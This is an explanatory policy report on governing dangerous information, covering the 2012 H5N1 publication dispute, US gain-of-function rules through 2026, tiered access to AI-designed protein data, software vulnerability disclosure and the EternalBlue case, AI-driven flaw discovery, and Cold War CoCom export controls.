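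On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers agreed to stop work on laboratory-modified H5N1 for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. The 1939 fission pact had collapsed within weeks, but this one was easier to keep because few laboratories did such work and the two leading groups had already written up their results.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 experts together in Geneva in mid-February, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. They considered publishing edited papers and giving the rest to approved recipients, but concluded that this was "not viable" for these two papers. One reason was that such a system would be hard to set up quickly under many countries' laws (The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012)). The group favoured full publication after a safety review and an effort to explain the research to the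 public. It also extended the pause, but only for modified viruses, so that laboratories could keep studying natural ones (CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012)).

### The board changes its mind

At the end of February Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded the work, announced that the government would ask the board to reconsider. The board met on 29 and 30 March. By then Kawaoka and Fouchier had revised their manuscripts. Board members received unpublished data on the natural spread of H5N1 and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

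NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) shows that the board's majority and minority read Fouchier's data differently. The majority thought his altered viruses did not appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the paper would not enable anyone to cause harm soon. The minority thought the viruses did appear to be both, so publishing the paper would enable someone to cause harm soon.

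The two sides also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected the details to help health officials recognise dangerous strains in animals and choose which vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that natural viruses might evolve differently from laboratory ones, so watching for Fouchier's changes could distract officials from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was too slow to detect a highly transmissible virus before it spread. The majority also worried that other countries would stop cooperating on flu if the United States seemed to be hiding useful health information.

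Kawaoka thought the board changed its mind because it better understood the research's public health value. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* covers the complaint by Michael Osterholm, a board member, that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. Ehrlich, a retired judge, saw a conflict of interest in letting an agency that had funded research take a full part in deciding whether to publish it. Much of the new evidence was secret, so outsiders could not judge whether it justified the new decision.

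The government accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed a licence from the Dutch government to send the details outside the European Union, the health minister, Edith Schippers, told parliament on 7 March. European export rules cover some knowledge about dangerous pathogens but exempt basic research. Dutch officials saw the licence requirement as their only legal tool, according to slides published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office.

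Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine (*Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, CIDRAP). He then applied for a licence under protest. Henk Bleker, a junior minister, granted it on 27 April, a week after the American government decided to follow its board's advice. Bleker relied heavily on the American decision, citing both it and the board's advice (*Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, Bleker 2012).

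The Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that scientists did not need export licences to publish. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013. In the summer of 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling, finding that the centre had already received its licence and so had nothing to sue over.

In *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015), the biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen explains that the appeal judges did not decide whether Fouchier's work was basic research or whether the government could demand a licence. Fouchier had sometimes called the work fundamental and sometimes described it as a search for vaccines. Van der Bruggen also points out that a scientist who published in a Dutch journal might formally need no licence, even though foreigners could read the article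 within minutes.

The government continued to enforce the rule. In October 2015 Schippers told parliament that the ruling had left the export control system intact, and that researchers had to check whether they needed a licence before publishing (*Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid*, Ziengs and Schippers 2015). American export rules are much looser about publishing because they exclude published information.

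### Why editing the papers could achieve little

Under the board's original plan, the journals would still have published the finding that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals. That was probably the most important finding for governments deciding how much to spend on vaccines, so the dispute was about how much value and danger the details added.

The danger is hard to estimate. Schippers thought a biological attack was unlikely, partly because an effective weapon is technically very complex to make, but she accepted that the consequences could be very large. Even with the full paper, an attacker would have needed a suitable laboratory and considerable skill. But both groups had used well-known techniques, so a skilled team might have succeeded without the full paper. The redactions would have been most useful against moderately skilled people, and nobody knows how many of them wanted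 to start a pandemic.

Editing a paper also does not prevent an accident with the existing virus samples, though it may reduce the number of other laboratories that repeat the work. The board found that both groups had worked under rigorous safety conditions. People who worried mainly about accidents wanted a say in whether such experiments took place.

The board, Ehrlich and many other critics agreed that review at publication comes too late. By the autumn of 2011, the groups had done the experiments, Fouchier had publicly described his results in Malta, and the authors expected credit for years of work. Ehrlich notes that the research clearly fell within categories that expert reports had marked for special scrutiny in 2004 and 2007. If the funders had applied those categories, they could have changed the experiments or agreed in advance on how to share the results.

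Early review has a weakness too, because scientists can't always predict what they will find. According to van der Bruggen, Fouchier's team was surprised that its virus spread through the air. Fouchier had helped advise on the Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity and believed that his project complied with it.

### From papers to experiments

The US government issued its first general policy on dual-use biology on 29 March 2012, while the board was meeting. Over the next 14 years, the government repeatedly changed the rules for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties.

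| Date | Measure | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Dual-use policy | Federal agencies review certain experiments they fund on listed pathogens |
| September 2014 | Policy for institutions | Universities must identify and review such experiments too |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | Funding pause | No new money for work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| 2017 | Framework for potential pandemic pathogens | The health department reviews the riskiest proposals before funding them |
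| May 2024 | Combined policy | A single set of rules covers more pathogens and experiments |
| May 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Agencies suspend "dangerous gain-of-function" research |
| July 2026 | Policy for stopping high-risk research | Federal funding for such research is prohibited |

The 2014 pause followed several accidents with dangerous pathogens in American government laboratories. The stricter funding conditions also affected the Netherlands, where part of the flu research depended on American money. Schippers explained that these projects could continue if they met the new conditions, and that projects with Dutch funding could continue anyway. A funding rule can therefore affect foreign laboratories without any export law, but only if they accept the funding.

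The system mostly does not cover private laboratories. The United States has no general law on laboratory safety and security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. A separate programme does control who may possess certain pathogens and toxins.

The COVID-19 pandemic, and suspicion about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, pushed the government to tighten its rules in 2024. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of weak oversight, gave the new policy an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that he thought it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. President Trump ordered a replacement one year later.

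### The policy of July 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), no longer depends on a list of pathogens. It defines dangerous gain-of-function research by a test with two parts. First, the research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
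- weakening useful immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- creating or restoring an extinct or eradicated agent

Second, the research must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that hospitals can't handle or serious losses in farming. The definition includes harm from information as well as from an escaped organism. The policy also covers "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.

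Research counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research if experts see a "non-trivial likelihood", meaning more than a remote possibility, that it might lead to one of the outcomes. A single independent body will review these proposals, normally within 90 days, to make sure they don't involve prohibited work. Scientists and universities that break the rules can lose their federal grants and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. Agencies also cannot fund life sciences research in "countries of concern".

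Publication is only a small part of the policy. Editors "could consider" stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous experiments, and a project's safety plan may require its scientists to alert a journal before they submit a paper.

Purely computational work remains eligible for funding, even if it uses AI to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes making an agent that meets the definitions. This exemption leaves computer scientists free to work on defences, but somebody could also publish a dangerous design without breaking the policy. A group of government agencies will monitor developments that combine AI and biology.

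ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, says on its web page of the same title (2026) that the policy turns several complex and subjective rules into "a single, clear standard". Many scientists find the standard unclear. Lipsitch, who supports tighter controls, thinks agencies could apply it in ways that range from "too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that stopping these kinds of research would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

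The critics have a good argument that the policy is vague. A microbiologist who studies how bacteria become resistant to a drug may easily produce one of the seven outcomes, so whether the work is prohibited depends almost entirely on how reviewers interpret "significant" consequences. A footnote also calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm, but doesn't specify how much benefit could exempt a project. The earlier suspension suggests that officials may interpret such terms broadly. About half of the 40 projects they paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

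Those projects were to stay paused until the agencies issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives 120 days for the guidance, which puts the deadline in mid-November, but the policy itself gives 120 days in one place and 180 in another.

### Sharing sensitive data through a third party

In October 2025 *Science* published a paper by researchers at Microsoft and their partners, who had solved, on a small scale, the problem the board could not solve in 2012. They had studied the software that DNA synthesis companies use to check orders for dangerous sequences. They used AI tools to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins on a computer, and found that the software missed many of the new versions.

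The team sent its sequences to four developers of screening software. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that the first tests left hundreds of potentially dangerous sequences unflagged, but after the developers improved their products, each one missed only a few per cent. The researchers had used another AI tool to estimate whether the redesigned proteins would work, so it is unclear how many of the missed sequences were real threats. They kept the problem confidential until companies had widely adopted the improvements, copying the way security researchers report software flaws.

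They then published the main findings and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how access works. A researcher tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the person is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by danger, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to what they will receive, which includes a promise not to pass the material on.

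IBBIS can release material when the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund this work permanently.

The H5N1 board had asked for something similar, but only when the papers were almost ready to print, and it left others to design the system. The Microsoft team had about two years and settled the terms with *Science* before publication. Its material was also easier to divide, because the companies that most needed the details had already received them and other readers could understand the main result without the dangerous sequences. Flu surveillance involves health officials and laboratories in many countries, so a useful list of recipients in 2012 would have been much longer and harder to agree on.

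Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally accepted tiered access for dangerous information. The scheme is new, and its success depends on the committee recognising dishonest applicants and approved users keeping their copies safe. If a user leaks a file, IBBIS can take action under the contract but cannot undo the leak.

Others want to extend the idea from data to software. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter proposes controlled access to AI tools that could help someone engineer a pathogen. University laboratories develop many of these tools and may find it difficult to control access, since few can afford to vet users and run a secure service for years after a research grant ends.

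## Does publishing software flaws make people safer?

Decades of argument among computer security specialists produced the routine that Microsoft's protein researchers borrowed. A software flaw differs from a bomb design because the software's maker can usually remove the danger by fixing the program. But the maker has to hear about the flaw, users have to install the fix, and a public warning reaches attackers too.

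A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and that has no fix. Someone who finds one can keep it secret or immediately publish the details to everyone, which is called full disclosure. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes once a fix is out or a deadline passes.

### From ignored reports to deadlines

In the early 1990s, many people who found a software flaw reported it to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports to software makers. CERT/CC published nothing about a flaw until a fix was ready. Schneier (2001), in *Crypto-Gram*, argued that this gave companies little reason to fix flaws quickly. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some companies threatened the researchers who had reported them.

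Frustrated researchers turned to Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, where they published full details of software flaws. Some included an exploit, working code that uses a flaw to break in. The researchers argued that attackers could find the same flaws themselves, that network managers needed the details to defend their systems, and that companies would act once their customers knew.

CERT/CC moved towards this position in October 2000. Hernan (2000) announced in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a message to Bugtraq, that the centre would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the fix required a change to a technical standard. Some critics still found this too slow. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology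 that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". The centre's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the rule in almost the same words.

A series of worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, revived the argument in 2001. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp (2001), who ran Microsoft's security response centre, named five recent worms, including Code Red and Nimda. He pointed out that researchers had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting every flaw the worms used. Some of the worms reused the published code and file names. Culp thought users needed a fix and a description of the risk, but not instructions for carrying out the attack.

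He also noted that companies had released fixes as much as a year before the worms appeared, and that few people had installed them. This is good evidence against the claim that publishing exploits frightens users into protecting themselves, but not against the claim that publicity makes companies write fixes. Not publishing the exploits would also have protected users who hadn't installed the fixes less than Culp implied, because a skilled attacker can compare a program before and after a fix to find out what changed.

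Microsoft and several security firms formed a group to discourage full disclosure, but the practice of giving vendors a deadline before publication outlasted appeals for restraint. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes a widely held view among security specialists that people who find flaws should disclose them in stages and eventually publish them. Such disclosure is now so routine that governments exempted it from their export controls on intrusion software.

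Project Zero, a team that Google set up in 2014 to look for zero-days, popularized a 90-day deadline for makers to fix a flaw before its details are published. Since 2021, if the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team has waited a further 30 days before publishing so that users can install the fix. In July 2025 it also began naming the company, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Willis (2025) explains that a chip company may finish a fix long before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on to their customers. The early announcement gives no technical details, but attackers do learn which product to examine.

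### One disclosure from report to patch

Project Zero reported a flaw in Windows to Microsoft on 5 October 2026, according to Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), a public list that the team updates. The report set a 90-day deadline of 3 January 2027. A company that receives such a report has to reproduce the flaw, find out which versions of its product it affects, write a fix and check that the fix doesn't break anything else.

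Microsoft released its fix on 13 October, its regular monthly update day, and the first users were protected that day. Project Zero could then keep its technical report private for up to 30 days, until 12 November. If Microsoft had done nothing, the team would have published the details in January.

Someone who reports a software flaw to a company and gets no answer can ask CERT/CC for help. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to reach the company. They plan to publish the flaw 45 days after they first try to contact the company, so it can't avoid publication by ignoring them.

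Project Zero's list shows 46 flaws reported in 2026 whose deadlines had passed by 3 November. Companies had dealt with 37 of them on time and three late, and six were still open. Five of those six were in Google's own Android system and Pixel phones, so even the company that sets the best-known deadline struggles to meet it. For 46 of the 57 flaws that companies had dealt with by then, Project Zero could not say when the fix first reached a user's device.

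### Does disclosure speed up fixes?

Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang studied flaws from the early 2000s and compared how quickly companies fixed them before and after the public learned of them. They estimated that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. The main difficulty is that people choose which flaws to publish. If they report the most dangerous ones privately, companies may fix those faster simply because they matter more.

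Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response* (2016) reanalysed the raw data and found that companies fixed privately reported flaws sooner. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concluded that private reports took about 35 per cent longer to fix, or 63 per cent in a revised model. But the 35 per cent figure seems to come from reading the first model backwards. In this kind of model a positive coefficient means a faster fix, and the combined coefficients for private reports are positive. The model also explained little of the variation, so the reanalysis doesn't strengthen the case for disclosure. The original estimate remains plausible, and it fits the complaints of people who had waited years for a fix.

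### Does disclosure bring more attacks?

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) measured attacks with 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers without real users. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so attacks are easy to recognise. The researchers chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit them during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws were still secret when the study began, so the researchers could see how attacks changed as those flaws became public.

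Attacks fell after a company fixed a flaw that was already public, but jumped and then declined after it fixed a secret one. Releasing a fix therefore discloses the flaw, and users who delay installing it can be in more danger than before. The evidence on secret flaws is thin, because only 38 of the 328 flaws were secret at the start and only five at the end. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

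In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the security company Symantec, studied its records of files downloaded on 11 million customers' computers. They began with publicly known flaws, identified malicious files that exploited them, and searched the older records for each file's first appearance. They found 18 zero-days, meaning flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously recognised as such. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. Fifteen of the 18 flaws were each used against fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

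After disclosure the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, though nobody can measure the effect as precisely as these figures suggest. The researchers counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections afterwards. Their method also missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts already knew about, including ones that attackers had hidden in documents or used through websites. And many of the later attacks must have failed because users had installed a fix or their antivirus software recognised the file, defences that the victims of the secret attacks didn't have.

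Comparing methods of disclosure is more useful for someone deciding what to do with a new flaw. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, but did not change their total number. If this is right, a private period before publication mainly gives defenders time, which helps only if they use it. A deadline pushes the company to do so. However, none of these studies measured the damage from successful attacks, and most of the data come from years when people installed far fewer updates automatically.

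### Flaws that governments keep

Intelligence agencies have a reason to keep zero-days secret, since a zero-day is useful for spying only until the software's maker fixes it. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from 2010, to decide which flaws to keep secret. An agency that finds or buys a zero-day submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other departments then say how much they or the public depend on the affected software, and whether they could use the flaw themselves. A board with members from these departments weighs the flaw's value for intelligence and police work against the danger to users, companies and foreign relations, and decides whether to tell the maker.

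The government published these rules only in November 2017, and the first figures came years later. *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence, says that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, including ten that it had considered in earlier years and reviewed again. The office did not know how many of the 39 had been fixed. The number of flaws that agencies kept is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government disclosed most of the flaws it reviewed or only a small share. Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, adds that loopholes let agencies leave some flaws out of the review.

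The best-known flaw that the NSA kept secret was in Windows. The agency built a hacking tool called EternalBlue around it and used the tool for more than five years, according to a Washington Post report discussed in Schneier's *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*. According to SC Magazine, some NSA staff thought the tool was so powerful that they wanted to warn Microsoft, but the agency did not.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools and tried to auction others. The NSA then told Microsoft about the flaw, and events moved quickly:

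| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a fix for supported versions of Windows |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May | The WannaCry worm uses it to spread, locking files and demanding payment |
| 27 June | The NotPetya worm uses it too, and destroys data |

WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers in at least 150 countries. It disrupted hospitals across England, and the British health department later put the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million. The White House estimated the worldwide damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

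Fortune (2017) reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison leaves out Microsoft's fix, which had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck. The NSA's late warning therefore protected everyone who had updated. NotPetya is a harder case because it could also use stolen passwords to spread to updated computers on the same network.

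If the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier, many of the infected machines would probably have had the fix by 2017, if only because their owners had replaced them or installed a later update. The benefit of not telling Microsoft was whatever the agency learned with the tool, and that information remains secret. The officials who reviewed the flaw seem to have considered the danger of someone else finding it more carefully than the danger of someone stealing the tool.

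### How often do others find the same flaw?

Even if nobody steals it, a secret flaw protects the agency that keeps it only until someone else finds it. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-days and their exploits. It estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile each year, and that a zero-day takes 6.9 years on average to become public.

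In the same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They examined more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software, such as the Firefox and Chrome browsers and the Android phone system, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent are discovered independently at least twice within a year.

Even small annual rates like these add up over time. If the chance of rediscovery is the same every year, *r*, then the chance that somebody else finds the flaw within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The NSA used EternalBlue for roughly five years, and RAND's figure for the average life of a flaw is 6.9 years.

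| Yearly rate | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 6.9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6% | 25% | 33% |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low) | 15% | 56% | 67% |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high) | 20% | 67% | 79% |

If RAND's rate is right, an agency that keeps a flaw for its average life will probably remain the only finder, whereas the other estimate implies that somebody else will probably find it too. The estimates differ partly because the researchers studied different kinds of flaws. Herr and his colleagues used flaws that people had reported to software makers, often for a reward, in programs that many others were searching at the same time. RAND's flaws came from professionals who wanted to keep them secret and may have preferred obscure ones. But RAND could count only the rediscoveries that became public, so it missed any foreign agency that found the same flaw and kept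 it secret.

The long-run figures in the table are probably too high for either source, because the rate falls over time as people find the easy flaws first. Even so, a government that keeps a flaw secret for years exposes everyone who uses the software to a substantial risk. The risk is greatest for popular programs, which are also the most useful targets for spying.

### When AI finds the flaws

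Both estimates describe human researchers. AI models could raise the rate a lot, because two people who give the same program to the same model may well get the same flaws. An agency that keeps a flaw secret because it expects no one else to find it for years would then have less reason to do so, and a company would have less time to write a fix.

In April 2026 Anthropic applied the idea of coordinated disclosure to a whole model. It decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it judged the model to be much better at hacking than earlier models. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, according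 to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy.

The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unsure how much better the model was in practice at finding flaws, which is mainly what defenders need in order to benefit from a head start. Quick exploitation helps an attacker who has just seen a new fix and wants to use the flaw before people install it. The honeypot study found that attacks jumped right after fixes were released, at a time when attackers still had to write their exploits by hand.

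The head start also lasted only about two months, less than the 90 days that Project Zero allows for fixing a single flaw. It ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, three days before the government used an export order against it. The public model's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations probably fixed some serious problems during the head start, but a small company that used their software still had to install the updates, and one that wrote its own software got no early access unless Anthropic had chosen it.

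Fixing flaws is now a bottleneck. By early May 2026 the US government's public database of flaws had 29,000 backlogged entries marked "Not Scheduled", *Policy Pulse* reported. The same month a federal agency gave other departments three days to fix one flaw that attackers were already using. Reports are also increasing. Project Zero's list shows that the team filed 46 between January and early August 2026 and another 61 by the end of October, including 14 to Apple on a single day. The list doesn't record how many of them AI found.

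Rushing out fixes is also risky, because a poorly tested fix can take a system down. After a series of technology failures in November, the US director of national intelligence blamed an NSA outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Publishing flaws after a fixed 45 or 90 days made sense when a company received a few serious reports at a time. If it receives hundreds, it has to leave some flaws unpatched or test its fixes less carefully, and publishing every flaw on schedule would mostly help attackers. But longer deadlines are risky too if attackers can find the same flaws with similar AI models.

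In July, the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that President Trump had ordered in June. It collects reports of flaws from many industries, checks them and decides which are most urgent, so that companies don't all scan the same programs. Before the launch, *Policy Pulse* had criticized the president's order for specifying how to test AI models' ability to find flaws without explaining how the findings would reach defenders. Gold Eagle fills part of that gap, but the White House's announcement sets no deadline for telling a software maker about a flaw or for publishing it.

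The director of the NSA is a member of the clearinghouse, as the law firm Steptoe notes. The agency has expertise that the project needs, but it also uses zero-days to spy. A company that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle would want to know whether the NSA may exploit it before a fix is ready, but the announcement doesn't cover this.

### Cryptography that nobody can patch overnight

A flaw in an encryption method is harder to handle than one in Windows. No single company can fix it, because thousands of products use the same method. Spies may also have stored old encrypted messages that they can read once the flaw is discovered. Publishing the flaw can start the move to a better method, but it can't protect those messages.

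On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on results that one of its internal models had found in lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. One paper described a new attack, a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems much faster than known methods. The other three supported the security of some lattice systems. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards, but expected others to improve it.

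The case for publishing was strong. The attack needs a kind of quantum computer that nobody is known to have. Governments and companies were choosing the cryptographic methods they would depend on for decades, and they needed to know about any weakness before they finished switching. Other cryptographers could check the work only if they could read it.

That week officials also discussed unpublished findings about cryptography now in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency described these findings as separate from Anthropic's papers. American officials urged organisations to switch to newer methods faster, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

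This resembles Project Zero's early announcement, since the officials said a problem existed but withheld the details. They were vaguer, however, and gave no product name or publication date. Companies also have to trust them more, because a company can't tell how urgent the danger is or whether an intelligence agency is using the weakness in the meantime. But the companies know what to switch to, and they can begin without knowing the unpublished findings.

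## What did international export controls achieve, and at what cost?

American encryption rules became much less effective once foreign buyers could get similar programs elsewhere. For most of the Cold War, the United States tried to block foreign supplies of other technologies by persuading its allies to refuse the same sales.

### How CoCom worked

The allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which began work in January 1950. Its members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and, from 1989, Australia, according to the political scientist Michael Mastanduno. They had no treaty, met privately in Paris, and kept separate lists for industrial goods, munitions and atomic energy.

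The industrial list was the most contentious because it covered goods with civilian uses. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that NATO could not match the Soviet bloc's numbers of troops and tanks, so it relied on better weapons. Advanced computers and machine tools helped make those weapons, and the allies wanted to keep their advantage in weapons technology.

A French company that wanted to sell a listed computer to Poland, for example, had to apply to the French government, which could refuse or ask CoCom for an exception. Any other member could then block the sale. Changing the lists also required unanimity, so one government could keep an outdated item under control or keep a new one off the lists. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States persuaded the other members to stop allowing exceptions, according to a 1987 study by the National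 Academies.

A declassified CIA assessment concluded that the members' veto made CoCom's controls more effective when they agreed, but let a single country obstruct the committee when their trade interests diverged. The analysts thought self-reporting was perhaps a greater weakness, because CoCom learned of a proposed sale only if the exporter told its government and the government told the committee.

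### Milling machines for submarines

Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group, exploited that weakness in the early 1980s. The Soviet Union wanted machines that could cut smoother, quieter propellers for its submarines, because navies find submarines mainly by listening for them. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* identifies the buyer as Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation linked to the KGB. Under the $17 million contract, Toshiba Machine made the milling machines and Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms manufacturer, supplied the electronic controllers.

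No CoCom member could legally sell such equipment to the Soviet Union. Some of the machines could move along nine axes at once, but Toshiba Machine described them to Japan's trade ministry as two-axis machines. According to TIMEWELL's *Export control violation case studies* (2026), the ministry then certified that they needed no licence, so CoCom had no application to veto. The machines went to the Soviet Union in 1983 and 1984. The allies found out because an employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom.

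Lawyers hired by Toshiba found that top managers at Toshiba Machine had knowingly authorised the sale, The Christian Science Monitor reported. A Tokyo court convicted the company and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software afterwards. The three-year limit for prosecuting the sale of the eight machines had run out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

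It is unclear how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. In September 1987 a White House statement called the sale a "graphic" example of damage to the allies' security (Reagan Library, 1987). Toshiba replied that the Soviets already had comparable French equipment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reported. The company had an interest in saying so, but Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before 1983, so the machines probably sped up work that was already under way.

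### The Soviet lag and the cost to Western firms

The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing while CoCom operated. As the CIA's doubts about semiconductors suggest, the controls were only one possible cause. Soviet planners contributed to the lag themselves when they decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 computers. IBM had been delivering these machines since 1965, but the Soviet versions went into production only in the early 1970s. Copying gave Soviet engineers access to IBM's software but committed them to a design that was already several years old. Export controls probably lengthened the lag by making newer computers and chip-making equipment harder to buy.

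In a National Academies study, economic consultant William Finan estimated that the controls directly cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. Including effects on other businesses, the total was $17.1 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Most of the direct loss came from lost sales to other Western countries, not to the Soviet bloc. Study panel members who visited Europe repeatedly heard that companies were switching to suppliers outside the United States.

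Finan's figures are estimates, because nobody could observe the sales that companies would have made under looser rules. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reported that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the study and its authors. But *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* makes clear that the panel had not proposed sending more technology to the Soviet bloc.

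In support of the controls, the Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet gains from Western technology cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. This can't simply be weighed against Finan's $9.3 billion, because it counts technology that the Soviet Union obtained despite the controls. Schelling's test requires an estimate of how much more the Soviet military would have gained without them, which neither side had.

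By 1991 the Soviet bloc was collapsing, and a second National Academies study proposed reversing CoCom's basic rule. Under the proposal, members would drastically shorten the industrial list and normally approve a sale if they could verify how the buyer would use the goods. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994.

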